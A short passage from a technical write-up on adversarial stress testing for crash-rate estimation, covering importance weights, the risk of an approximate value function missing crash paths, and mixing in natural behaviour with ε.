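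They leave a precise estimate of the crash rate to future work. The weights would be easy to calculate because the tester knows every disturbance's natural and test probabilities. But if the approximate v is wrongly zero along some path to a crash, the test would never take that path. Mixing in natural behaviour, as the highway method does with ε, would keep every such path possible.
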